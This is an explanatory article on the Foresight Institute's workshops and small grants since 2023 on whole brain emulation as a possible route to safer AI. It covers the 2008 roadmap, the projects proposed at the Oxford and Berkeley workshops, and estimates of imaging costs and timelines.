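# The Foresight Institute's workshops and grants on brain emulation for AI safety, since 2023

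## What brain emulation is and why AI safety researchers took an interest

Whole brain emulation (WBE), often called "uploading", is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular brain into software. The copy would reproduce the brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, has promoted ambitious technologies since 1986. Since 2023 it has held workshops and given grants to find out whether emulation, or something short of it, could come soon enough to reduce the danger from advanced AI.

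AI safety researchers worry that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to align it, which means making it pursue what its makers or humanity want. Some of them see a copied human mind as a possible way around this problem, because it would be software with a person's abilities that already cared about the things people care about.

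### From a brain to a running model

Most discussion of how to copy a brain starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute had held a workshop in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing. Foresight held its own first workshop on the subject in May 2023, with Sandberg as co-chair, partly to revisit the roadmap. The organisers knew of no comprehensive assessment since then, and the wish for an update eventually led to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

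Brain emulation begins with a scan. The scanning methods that Sandberg and Bostrom thought most plausible destroy the brain, because technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, can be 50 nanometres wide or less, and the 2007 participants settled on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At the time, only electron microscopy, which uses electrons instead of light, seemed able to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

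In the next step, translation, software aligns the images, corrects distortions, fills in missing data, traces every neuron through the stack and marks its synapses. The result is a connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, and the work of mapping one is called connectomics. To run a simulation, a modeller also needs to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each kind of cell fires and how both change as the animal learns. Inferring as much of this as possible from the scan is called structure-to-function translation. A connectome can be available long before this information is, as with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that detailed electrical measurements of those neurons were still lacking, probably because the cells are so small and hard to probe.

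Finally a computer has to run the model, along with a simulated body and possibly a simulated environment for the body to act in.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, though in ordinary speech both would be called simulation. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them. In their formal version, a system has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with a state X, a rule F and an output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A chatbot that had learned to write exactly as a certain person writes would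 match some of that person's outputs, but it would not be an emulation, because nothing inside it would have to correspond to the person's neurons.

No model of a brain could meet this definition if it were taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so small errors in the model's starting state would grow until its behavior no longer matched the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains work despite being noisy. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, it behaves in a way that the original might equally well have behaved.

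A larger assumption, called scale separation, is that below some level of detail the exact physics stops mattering to what the brain does. Computers have such a level, since one can copy a machine's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits. In an informal poll, the 2007 workshop participants mostly placed the brain's equivalent somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if such a level exists. Engineers could then in principle copy a mind without a theory of how minds work, as long as they had the parts, the connections and the local rules by which each part changes. That is much of the attraction for people who doubt that anyone will produce a theory of human values in time.

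The roadmap also ranks levels of success. A "species generic" emulation would act and learn as human beings in general do. At a higher level, an "individual" emulation would keep most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. Partial brain emulation, a working model of some parts or functions of a brain, such as the retina, is separate from these levels.

By the time of Foresight's second workshop, participants were distinguishing this scan-based route from quicker ones. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, calls the scan-based route high-fidelity (hi-fi) emulation. Low-fidelity (lo-fi) emulation skips the full structural scan and uses machine learning to train a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity. Its proponents expect it to be faster and cheaper. By the roadmap's definitions, though, a lo-fi model may be closer to a simulation,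 because it can match the recordings without having the same internal causes as the brain. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. It does not copy the brain by itself, but it can supply recordings for lo-fi emulation or connect a living person to an AI system.

### The argument from human values

Sandberg and Bostrom opened their roadmap with scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons to care about emulation. They did not list protection from AI as a reason, and they mentioned AI as a competing technology that might arrive first.

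The safety argument was already circulating in the small community that worried about AGI. Anna Salamon's abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* cites an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The participants had chosen to attend, so the poll mainly shows that the idea had a following. *Two MIRI talks from AGI-11* (MIRI, 2014) records that Salamon and Carl Shulman, then on the staff of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument for a conference talk in 2011.

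The core argument is that anyone who builds an AI from scratch has to give it human values, by writing them down or by training, and that most possible sets of values would be disastrous in a powerful system. Copying a human brain would avoid the need to instill values. "They have our values," Salamon said of emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. According to Rao's summary of Foresight's 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford University made the same point there, saying that a successful emulation should share the values of biological humans, so nobody would need to specify its initial values. A working group at the workshop used the phrase "aligned by default".

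Much depends on what counts as "successful." *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by Bostrom, gives two of his reservations: keeping a person's values might take a more faithful copy than doing a job would, and people are often not very nice to begin with. In an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected crude emulations with distorted, "human-ish" minds to arrive before faithful ones. Avramidou spent much of her talk on value drift, the chance that emulations would lose their initial human values as they copied themselves and adapted to a new environment.

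Supporters see two uses for good copies of human brains. First, emulations could work on alignment, and since they would be software, people could run many at once and run them fast. Salamon took the example of a project four years ahead of its nearest rival, the lead she credited to the United States in the race for the atomic bomb. If that project had emulations running a thousand times faster than biological brains, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. The figure depends on fast hardware being plentiful when the first emulation appears. Second, emulations free of biological limits on speed and memory might keep human minds from falling hopelessly behind AGI.

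Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could build AGI sooner than biological ones. She valued emulation as a starting point for building AGI more carefully. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI. Faster hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI, and this is still critics' main objection to the whole programme.

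### Why the question came back in 2023

For about a decade, the idea remained a marginal topic in AI safety. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, held an online workshop on it in March 2019. According to Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn compared keeping up with AI through emulation to helping horses compete with cars at the workshop. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile of the field by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, said emulation could be achieved this century unless other forms of AI came first and changed the course of events.

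In the introduction to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, wrote that earlier discussions had assumed emulation was a long way off, while guesses about AGI varied so widely that no one could tell which would arrive first. More recently, many people had come to expect AGI sooner. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher who spoke at the workshop, had cut her own estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five. Some people therefore began to ask whether a deliberate push could bring emulation forward. Speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones is called differential technology development. Duettmann described emulation as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", which would make it protective.

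She made the strategy depend on three conditions:

- AGI timelines are not "ultra-short".
- A concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly.
- The acceleration does not bring other risks or ethical concerns.

The first two conditions depend on when emulation arrives relative to AGI. Forecasts of earlier AGI made emulation seem urgent, but also made it less likely to arrive in time, because neuroscience would have fewer years to develop it. Saad (2025), writing in the journal *Analytic Philosophy*, judged progress toward fine-grained emulation of the human brain modest compared with progress in deep learning, and thought such emulations might not be feasible for decades. The third condition covers the spread of neuroscience findings into AI, which had worried Salamon, and harm to the emulations themselves, which might be conscious.

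### The neurotechnology workshop of January 2023

Four months before the Oxford meeting, a smaller group compared emulation with other ways of using neurotechnology for alignment. The idea for the session came from a Foresight gathering in Paris in November 2022. Thiergart's account, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023), appeared on the forum LessWrong on 22 May, the day the Oxford workshop opened. It carries a warning that it is preliminary and does not represent any single participant's views.

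Sixteen technical researchers and specialists met for two hours. David Dalrymple, then a researcher at Oxford, gave a keynote, and the participants brainstormed and sorted their ideas into six clusters.

| Approach | How it might help with alignment |
|---|---|
| BCIs that extract human knowledge | An AI learns from brain recordings, which may hold more of people's values and intentions than text or images do |
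| Neurotechnology that enhances people | Safety researchers think or cooperate better |
| Study of how people form values | Developers build the same mechanisms into AI |
| "Cyborgism" | People and AI systems think in combination, for example with brain recordings steering a model |
| Whole brain emulation | Copies with human values compete with AGI, or a team of them works on aligning it |
| BCIs that create a reward signal | An AI learns from people's measured well-being or their reactions to its proposed actions |

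The participants then split into groups of their own choosing, and each group ranked the six approaches on a single measure. The group on timelines assumed that the neuroscience would go very well, and the group on impact assumed that each approach was certain to succeed and ignored the date of AGI. Even with these generous assumptions, the results were discouraging, because the approaches ranked as most useful for alignment were also ranked as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, ranked as slow and difficult without being correspondingly useful. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers quickly did that ranking themselves, and Thiergart advises readers to treat its results with caution. The other rankings also deserve some caution, because they are the quick judgments of a few people about six broad categories.

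The write-up's reasoning is sounder than its rankings. Neurotechnology depends on new hardware, which has historically improved more slowly than software, and anything that goes into a human body has to pass safety and ethical review. Mapping a brain from its synapses up might not reach the whole human brain before AGI. Measuring living brains from outside gives useful results along the way, but functional MRI, the standard method, has a resolution of only about a millimetre and a second, which is far too coarse to see single neurons. Electrodes can pick out single cells, but they damage too many others to be used across a whole brain.

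Participants counted emulation among the most uncertain of the six technologies. Thiergart notes that its uses in medicine, entertainment and life extension might attract commercial investors, but that these investors might care little about alignment or about whether the technology should stay confidential. Putting all resources into emulation could speed up its development, but could also produce nothing useful by the time AGI arrived. The write-up therefore recommends small explorations of many approaches, and advises against moving substantial money from one to another until somebody has studied the trade-offs more closely. It also suggests that any technology that adds more to AI's capabilities than to its alignment should possibly not count as an alignment approach.

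## The Oxford workshop of May 2023: plans for emulation within a decade

About thirty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders met outside Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023 for a workshop chaired by Duettmann and Sandberg. In its announcement, *EA relevant Foresight Institute workshops in 2023*, Foresight billed the workshop as a satellite to the London conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety research. The participants were to test Duettmann's conditions for the strategy, review the technology and lay out plausible paths to a full emulation.

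The first day was mostly talks. About twenty people spoke in the four and a half hours set aside, so most had little more than ten minutes. The participants then formed working groups. Each group had two hours the next morning to turn an idea into a project, and presented it after lunch. Everyone voted, and the three most popular projects won small grants. Nobody had time to work out the projects' budgets and durations properly, so those figures are first guesses.

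Sandberg called his opening talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?", and the other speakers' expectations varied about as widely. Sandberg saw gradual but significant progress since the 2008 roadmap. The economist Robin Hanson described a future economy of cheap emulations working long hours for subsistence wages, and suggested it could begin in the next century. Other speakers considered timelines of five or ten years.

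### Three arguments that emulation could come soon

Robert McIntyre, who headed the brain-preservation company Nectome, had the shortest timetable. He had taken up preservation after concluding that a full scan of a human brain would be incredibly hard, but by the time of the workshop the outlook was very different. *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities* (McIntyre, 2023) discussed uploading a human brain within five years.

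The plan began with a scan of the brain's fine anatomy, including every synapse, which McIntyre thought would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The next step was to translate the scan into a working model. Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, learn the structure of language from examples without being given the grammar, and McIntyre suggested that they could also learn the "structural language of the brain". The whole chain from image to working model would have to be differentiable, meaning that engineers could calculate how a small change in any setting would affect the final result. They could then compare the model's output with the real animal's, trace the error back through every step and adjust all the steps together, which is how they train ordinary neural networks. They would practise on simpler brains before attempting a human one.

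A scan records only one instant, so plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain learns and remembers, needed a separate solution. McIntyre proposed a transformer with an infinite context window, meaning that the model could take an unlimited amount of input into account at once. Memories from before the upload would presumably be stored in the model's fixed connections and later ones in its context, and McIntyre raised the possibility of a distinction between the two.

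The price of the scan looks far too low for the microscopes of the time. A year later, Collins, Huffman and Koene compared the leading types in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Their figures imply that imaging a human brain in one year would take more than $3 billion worth of the fastest microscopes. The translation step lacks enough training data. Language models had an enormous supply of text to learn from, but nobody has a comparable collection of brains with both structure and activity recorded.

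Dalrymple, who had given the keynote in January, allowed more time. Dalrymple, in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*, relied less on a single leap by AI and more on laboratory work. Put in order, the plan ran roughly as follows:

1. Machines slice the brain and distribute the slices among many microscopes that work in parallel.
2. Technicians swell the tissue in a gel, so that light microscopes can resolve its synapses. This is expansion microscopy.
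3. They add antibodies with fluorescent tags, which attach to the receptors at each synapse. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane at a time, can then image them.
4. Other researchers experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, to learn how structure relates to function.
5. An AI system uses the results to fill in the parameters that a destructive scan cannot show, and the researchers check its answers against slices and organoids.

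The receptors matter because they help determine how a synapse responds to a signal. Dalrymple rejected electron microscopy with lipid staining, which shows the outlines of cells, and Collins and colleagues also consider its poor compatibility with molecular labels a disadvantage. But tracing programs follow those outlines, and Dalrymple acknowledged that tracing axons would be difficult. Dalrymple also ruled out "neural dust", tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound.

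The fourth and fifth steps matter most and are also the least certain. An organoid or a slice has no body and lacks a whole brain's long-range connections, so parameters that fit it well might not fit the same kind of cell in a living person.

Dalrymple also expected difficulty in moving data around the running model, because the simulated brain's parts are so densely connected. Michael Andregg gave a talk on the hardware. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation*, Andregg (2023) divided the requirements into processors, memory and the interconnects that carry data between processors, and thought that most estimates overlooked communication. One neuron can signal to thousands of others, and in a large machine many of those will sit on different processors. Delivering signals may therefore take more effort than doing arithmetic with them. Andregg put the cost of networking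 equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. At that price, for example, a machine that moved a million gigabits per second would need $10 million of equipment. Andregg's company, Fathom Radiant, was building optical computers, so Andregg had a commercial as well as a technical reason to emphasize connections.

Even so, Andregg thought that computing might be less of an obstacle than people assumed, and expected the requirements to fall over the following five to ten years. He saw building the model as the neglected part. He was assuming that it would be enough to simulate the brain at the circuit level, as neurons passing signals through synapses, and leave out most of the biology around them. Several other speakers doubted that this would be enough.

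### Missing biology and accumulating errors

Renaud Jolivet, a cellular neuroscientist at Maastricht University, objected that the earlier speakers had overlooked glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which by Jolivet's figure make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Jolivet said that glia have many functions, contribute to computation and change their structure over time, and that there were no computational models of what they do. Scanning glia would be easier than modelling them, because an electron microscope images everything in the slice, but a modeller would still not know what rules to give them. This problem is more serious if glia process information themselves than if they mostly set background conditions for neurons, which a model could perhaps approximate.

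Barry Bentley had data from the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers can record from neurons throughout the living animal, see which ones are active together and compare the result with the wiring diagram. According to Bentley, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. He took this as a sign of extrasynaptic signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals that drift to cells it has no synapse with.

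The 1% figure does not establish that by itself. Two neurons will also be active together if a third drives both, or if a signal passes from one to the other through intermediate cells, and ordinary synapses are enough for either. Bentley's other evidence is more direct. Molecular studies of the worm show that most neurotransmitter receptors are on cells that receive no synapses from the cells that produce the matching transmitter. A connectome would miss these routes. Labelling receptors, as Dalrymple proposed, would show where the chemicals are received, but not how far each one travels. Extrasynaptic signals may also matter more in a worm about a millimetre long, where chemicals do not have far to drift, than in a human cortex.

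Dmitri "Mitya" Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation, a private research funder, argued that the usual picture of a neuron, which receives inputs and passes on an output, is too simple. He proposed treating each neuron as a feedback controller, like a thermostat that acts on its surroundings and adjusts according to what comes back. Such a neuron could learn from information available at its own location, without the error signals that engineers send backwards through artificial networks. This would help modellers, because emulation depends on local rules. But Chklovskii's account of those rules was a hypothesis, fifteen years after a roadmap had assumed that scientists could find them.

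Randal Koene, co-founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, worried more about accumulating errors than about any one missing part. He wanted to shorten the path to emulation, and argued that collecting data was not enough. A scan passes through many stages before it becomes a running model, and each adds errors. If five successive stages each preserved 95% of what mattered, only 77% would be left at the end. Estimating a circuit's parameters is also hard because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Ten synapses with ten possible strengths each allow ten billion combinations, and a cubic millimetre of cortex has vastly more synapses. Koene proposed agreeing on measures of success and collecting data for validation, starting with circuits simulated on a computer, where researchers know every true value and can therefore see any error in the reconstruction.

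Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, raised the problem of money. Two things might motivate people to pay for emulation, Cannell said: the wish to live on, and the value of uploaded brains as workers. For the second, the total cost of an emulation would have to be no higher than the cost of AGI:

scanning + imaging + running ≤ AGI

Cannell concentrated on imaging, whose cost has to compete with that of training an AI. As training gets cheaper, a given scan becomes harder to justify commercially. This matters less to anyone who wants emulations for safety and would pay extra for human values, and Cannell considered expensive uploads as an upfront investment in making AGI behave as people want.

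### Eight projects and a vote

Two groups drew on the idea of testing methods where the right answer is known, while other groups planned to start with animals. The table follows the order of the votes.

| Project | What the group wanted to do | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative Analysis of Static Neuroimaging Modalities | Survey the methods for scanning preserved brains | $5,000 to $50,000 | 4–6 months |
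| Minimum Emulation NextUp | Emulate a simple neural system, measure the result and move to harder ones | $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or just under $1 million plus building costs | About a year for a proof of concept |
| Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Alignment | Test many uses of BCIs in parallel | Under $1 million per experiment | Under 6 months for the first experiments |
| The Neural Pretty-Printer | Turn artificial networks into realistic images of brain tissue | $750,000 | 6 months |
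| Minimum Viable Upload Search | Find the simplest organism or slice of tissue worth uploading | About $50,000 | 6 months |
| Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads | Model a mouse from recordings of its whole life | About $10 million | Not given |
| ML Analogue for Recovering Function | Damage artificial networks as a scan would, then repair them | Not given | 1–6 months or more |
| Holistic Computational Framework for the Brain | Model glia and non-synaptic signals along with neurons | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a complete model |

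Minimum Emulation NextUp set fundraising goals of $600,000 for software tools and $2 million for the biological work, well above the range in its own estimate.

The Neural Pretty-Printer would reverse the usual process of reconstructing a brain from images. The group would convert an artificial neural network into a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment model, which divides each neuron into short segments and calculates the electrical currents through each segment's membrane. The group would then draw the model as a picture of neurons and synapses. Anyone with brain-reconstruction software could run it on the picture and check whether the recovered network gave the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. One unsolved problem was how to arrange the neurons in space without overlap.

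The ML Analogue project was simpler and probably cheaper, needing an imaging researcher and a machine learning engineer. They would delete information from an artificial neural network, imitating what a real scan misses, and see how much of its ability they could restore. If nobody can repair an artificial network when every connection was originally known, there is little reason to expect success with a brain. Success would be weaker evidence about brains, because artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones.

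The mouse project cost 200 times as much as the search for a minimum upload, and its supporters hoped it would succeed without anyone having to work out how the brain works. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* (2023) lists Cannell, the writer Gwern Branwen and the philosopher Robert Long among the people interested in it. Researchers would film and record a mouse throughout its life. A machine learning system would then infer an artificial network that could have produced the mouse's behaviour and that fits what biologists know about mouse brain wiring. This network would be the mouse's virtual twin. To test it, the researchers would give the twin and the mouse, at two years old, tasks new to both, and they would scan the mouse's connectome as a further check.

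The new tasks are the best part of the design, because a model that merely matched old recordings would be more likely to fail in an unfamiliar situation. However, many different networks could still produce the same behaviour, and video of a mouse contains little information about states that never affect its movements. The connectome scan is needed for this reason, so the final step of the cheap approach still depends on the expensive technology it was meant to avoid.

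The Holistic Computational Framework came last in the vote, although it was the only project devoted to the gaps that Jolivet and Bentley had described. Its timetable probably counted against it, since the model would take fifty years and the workshop had been convened to achieve emulation before AGI. The low ranking did not show that the other groups could leave out glia.

### The three winners

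The prizes were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, enough to start a project but not to carry it out. The imaging survey won first prize, and its contributors planned to spend the grant on another workshop, where they would write the survey. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 2* (2023) lists among them Logan Collins, then at Washington University in St. Louis, and Todd Huffman of the connectomics organisation E11 Bio. They wanted to compare existing and speculative imaging methods by resolution, speed, cost and the ability to tag molecules. A funder could then choose which to develop.

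Second place went to an entry that Foresight's awards list calls "Simple Set of Neurons". It seems to combine Minimum Emulation NextUp with the Minimum Viable Upload Search, since Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 6* (2023) and Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 6 Part 2* (2023) describe the two halves and list the same people, including Koene and Andregg. The group planned to look for the smallest system that could hold a memory, upload that system and verify that the memory had survived. It wanted an animal that had fewer neurons than *C. elegans*, was transparent enough to image and was easy to teach. The candidate systems included rotifers and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, and a slice of human brain in which researchers would write and read a memory with light. The experiments were meant to show how fine a scan has to be to preserve memory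 and let the upload go on learning. The $2,000 would pay one contributor to write a full experimental specification and submit it to funders.

The third winner, on BCIs, had a method for choosing between experiments when nobody knew which would work and there was little money to find out. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* (2023) describes three kinds of experiment. Researchers could use BCIs to increase people's abilities. They could train a generative model on human brain data and use it in place of human judges when training an AI. Or they could use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, as a bottleneck in a superintelligent AI. If that layer could represent only states found in human brains, the hope was that the AI could not think in ways that no human does.

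The group compared this to a multi-armed bandit, the mathematician's name for a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, while a gambler who keeps sampling all of them wastes money on the bad ones. An "upper confidence bound" rule balances the two. In its standard form, the gambler calculates for each option *i*

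U_i = m_i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

and picks the option with the highest U. Here m_i is the option's average result so far on a scale from 0 to 1, n_i is the number of times the gambler has tried it, and t is the total number of trials of all options. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an option accumulates trials and grows slowly while the gambler neglects it.

Suppose a funder has paid for twelve experiments on three uses of BCIs. The funder has tried A eight times, with an average result of 0.6, B three times, with an average of 0.5, and C once, with a result of 0.1. The scores are then:

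- A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 12 / 8) = 1.39
- B: 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 3) = 1.79
- C: 0.1 + √(2 ln 12 / 1) = 2.33

The funder tries C next despite its bad result, because one trial is weak evidence. If C scores 0.1 again, its total falls to 1.70, B's rises to 1.81, and the funder tries B next. With enough trials, the bonuses become small and most of the money goes to whichever approach is best. The group therefore planned to start with many experiments in parallel and narrow them down over time.

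The rule is a sensible way to think about the problem, but the formula would be little help here. Mathematicians have proved that, over many trials, a gambler who follows it loses relatively little compared with one who knew the best option from the start. That is different from the claim in Foresight's description of the prize that the rule would maximise the probability of overall success. At up to $1 million per experiment, a funder could not afford many trials. In the early rounds the bonus is larger than the whole scale of results, so the rule amounts to trying everything in turn. It also needs a score after each trial, and nobody has a way to measure how much a BCI experiment has improved the alignment of a future AI.

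The $1,000 was for a smaller job, a "tech tree" of BCIs for AI safety. This is a map of present and expected capabilities and how each might reduce the danger from AI.

### What came of the winning projects

The imaging survey has the clearest result of the three, a 2024 comparison of imaging methods, though its connection to the grant is an inference. Collins and Huffman, both members of the winning group, wrote the comparison with Koene. They thank Sandberg for helpful discussions but do not mention the grant. It does much of what the group had promised, but is limited to electron microscopy and to expansion combined with light-sheet microscopy.

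Collins and colleagues used published speeds and prices to calculate how long $100 million worth of the fastest microscopes would take to image an entire brain.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion with light-sheet microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes for $100 million | 200 | 333 |
| Mouse brain | About 8 months | About 5 days |
| Human brain | 1,667 years | 34 years |

The human brain takes much longer because it has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Both columns show best-case estimates. The electron microscopy figure appears to assume that the instruments run continuously. If they ran 65% of the time, as their builders assumed in their own estimate, the human brain would take closer to 2,500 years.

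The expansion figure assumes an imaging method and a degree of swelling that nobody had combined. In the original experiment, another team swelled tissue from a mouse's olfactory bulb to twice its size and imaged it in ten days, but the images were too coarse to reconstruct some synapses and some dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. Collins and colleagues assumed that swelling the tissue 4.5 times would be enough, and multiplied the imaging time accordingly. They also assumed that someone would find a way to cut a large brain into blocks for expansion without losing tissue at the cuts, though no proper method existed.

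Microscopes would be only part of the cost. The raw images of a human brain would take up about 206 exabytes, and at 2023 prices the hard disks would cost $2.3 billion, more than twenty times McIntyre's limit for the whole scan, though compression could reduce this a great deal. Tracing the neurons was a worse bottleneck than imaging them, because no software could do it accurately enough without people correcting its mistakes. Collins and colleagues thought a mouse connectome was feasible within about a decade, at a cost of at least several hundred million dollars. They suggested that a human connectome by expansion microscopy would take 25 to 50 years, but called that estimate highly uncertain. They recommended exploring X-ray methods, which Collins had promoted at the workshop, before anyone made an enormous investment in a human connectome.

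If the $3,000 prize did contribute to this work, it was money well spent. The work gave later planners explicit assumptions to dispute, and it is strong evidence against a human upload within five years by either method it covers.

The second project is harder to trace. At the 2024 workshop, Koene presented a platform on which researchers could practise turning scans into working models, beginning with simple problems whose answers are known. Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* also lists a "Brain Emulation Challenge" among its activities. The approach closely resembles the one that won second prize, but that may only be because Koene had argued for it all along. It is unclear whether the group finished its specification or found a funder, and whether the BCI group built its tech tree.

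### The participants' survey and the second roadmap

The organisers also asked participants when they expected AGI. According to the Foresight Institute's report, participants gave varying likelihoods for its arrival within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, with a trend toward taking short timelines seriously. The survey was informal and the report includes no percentages, so the answers show the mood of a self-selected group and are not a forecast. Participants disagreed about whether one AGI would dominate or many would coexist. Their fears included misuse, extinction and AI-driven totalitarian regimes.

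Besides the familiar argument about human values, they suggested that work on emulation might produce new ways to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly, or new kinds of feedback for training them. They also worried that the same neuroscience would speed up AI.

The obstacles participants listed were mostly institutional. Neuroscience is usually done by small teams that want to understand something and publish it within a few years. Emulation would probably need a large organisation with a common plan, and the work would be closer to very expensive engineering. Academic careers do not reward such risky work, which makes recruiting hard, and many neuroscientists regard emulation as science fiction. Participants also thought that the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar attempt to simulate the brain, had damaged the field's credibility.

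They also had ethical concerns about invasive procedures on people, failed uploads, breaches of a copied person's privacy and the mistreatment of emulations. Long argued in his talk that emulations are an easy case for AI welfare because they are similar enough to humans to be considered conscious. If he is right, a faulty early upload could be a suffering person, and the trial and error that most of the plans relied on would harm people.

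The participants broadly agreed that the field needed a new roadmap to replace the one from 2008. They outlined its goals, audience and chapters, and Foresight hoped to publish it at the next workshop, in 2024. The winning imaging group intended to contribute its findings. Sandberg, Koene, Thiergart and three others were still working on the roadmap when that workshop took place, according to Rao, and estimated that they needed a few more months. In November 2024 Isaak Freeman and a co-author began an article about brain emulation, which grew into the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

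## The Berkeley workshop of May 2024: four routes from neuroscience to safer AI

Foresight held its next emulation workshop at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Duettmann and Sandberg chaired again, and about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders came, twice as many as at the Oxford workshop. In the invitation, Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), the organisers still put emulation first, but they now wanted to know which neurotechnologies of any kind could safely advance soon enough to matter if AGI came early.

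Participants began with four "pathways" to aligned AI: high-fidelity emulation, low-fidelity emulation, brain-computer interfaces and "prosocial" AI. The last two do not require copying a brain, so the question was broader than at Oxford. Participants were asking whether anything neuroscientists knew, or could soon learn, would make AI safer, much as the smaller group had in January 2023.

After three rounds of short talks, the participants voted on the approaches and sorted themselves into working groups. Rao, who wrote the workshop's report, includes a table of the benefits and risks they came up with. In condensed form:

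| Route | Method | Claimed benefit | Risks the participants listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | Copy a brain from a detailed scan | A faithful copy has human values and could compete with AGI | Great difficulty; arrival after AGI; crude early versions; partial results that help AGI developers |
| Lo-fi emulation | Train a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity | Human-like AI that developers can easily modify, possibly in time | Too little data; failure in unfamiliar situations; abuse of the data and models; models that might suffer |
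| BCIs and gene editing | Make people more capable | Smarter people have a better chance of solving alignment | Faster development of unsafe AGI; concentration of power; changed values; damage to mental health |
| Prosocial AI | Build traits such as empathy into AI | AI that is kinder and also more capable | AI that understands feelings without caring about them; lack of interest from the main AI developers |

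The full table also has an entry for "brain-like AGI", which would use the brain's principles without copying anybody's brain. Participants thought it might be easier to interpret and control, but that research on it could also help someone build unaligned AGI sooner.

The table lists both hi-fi emulation and prosocial AI as solving alignment completely. Nobody at the workshop had evidence for such a strong claim, and the talks better show how much progress researchers had made on each route.

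### Copying the structure of a brain

Daniel Berger of Harvard University described the most detailed map yet of a piece of human brain, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. A surgeon had removed the tissue to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. According to *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024), the Harvard team cut it into more than 5,000 slices and spent 326 days imaging them with an electron microscope. Software from Google then aligned the images, traced the cells and marked about 150 million synapses. The data came to 1.4 million gigabytes.

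Rao puts the number of cells at about 50,000. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 57,000. In Jain's breakdown, only 16,000 of the cells are neurons and 32,000 are glia, which Jolivet had accused modellers of overlooking.

The sample is about a millionth of a whole brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*. At the same speed, one microscope would need almost 900,000 years to image the whole brain and would produce 1.4 trillion gigabytes of data. Faster instruments working in parallel would cut the time greatly, and Collins presented an X-ray method at Berkeley that might cut it further. Still, the map shows that scanning works on human tissue and that the remaining problem with that step is scale.

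It also gives a reason for a complete scan. An axon usually makes a single synapse with each cell it contacts, but a few pairs of neurons share more than fifty. The team's statistics suggest that this is not chance, though the epilepsy or the drugs for it could be responsible. A model that filled in missing wiring from averages would leave out these unusually strong connections. Nobody knows what they do, and a better scan alone would not be enough to find out.

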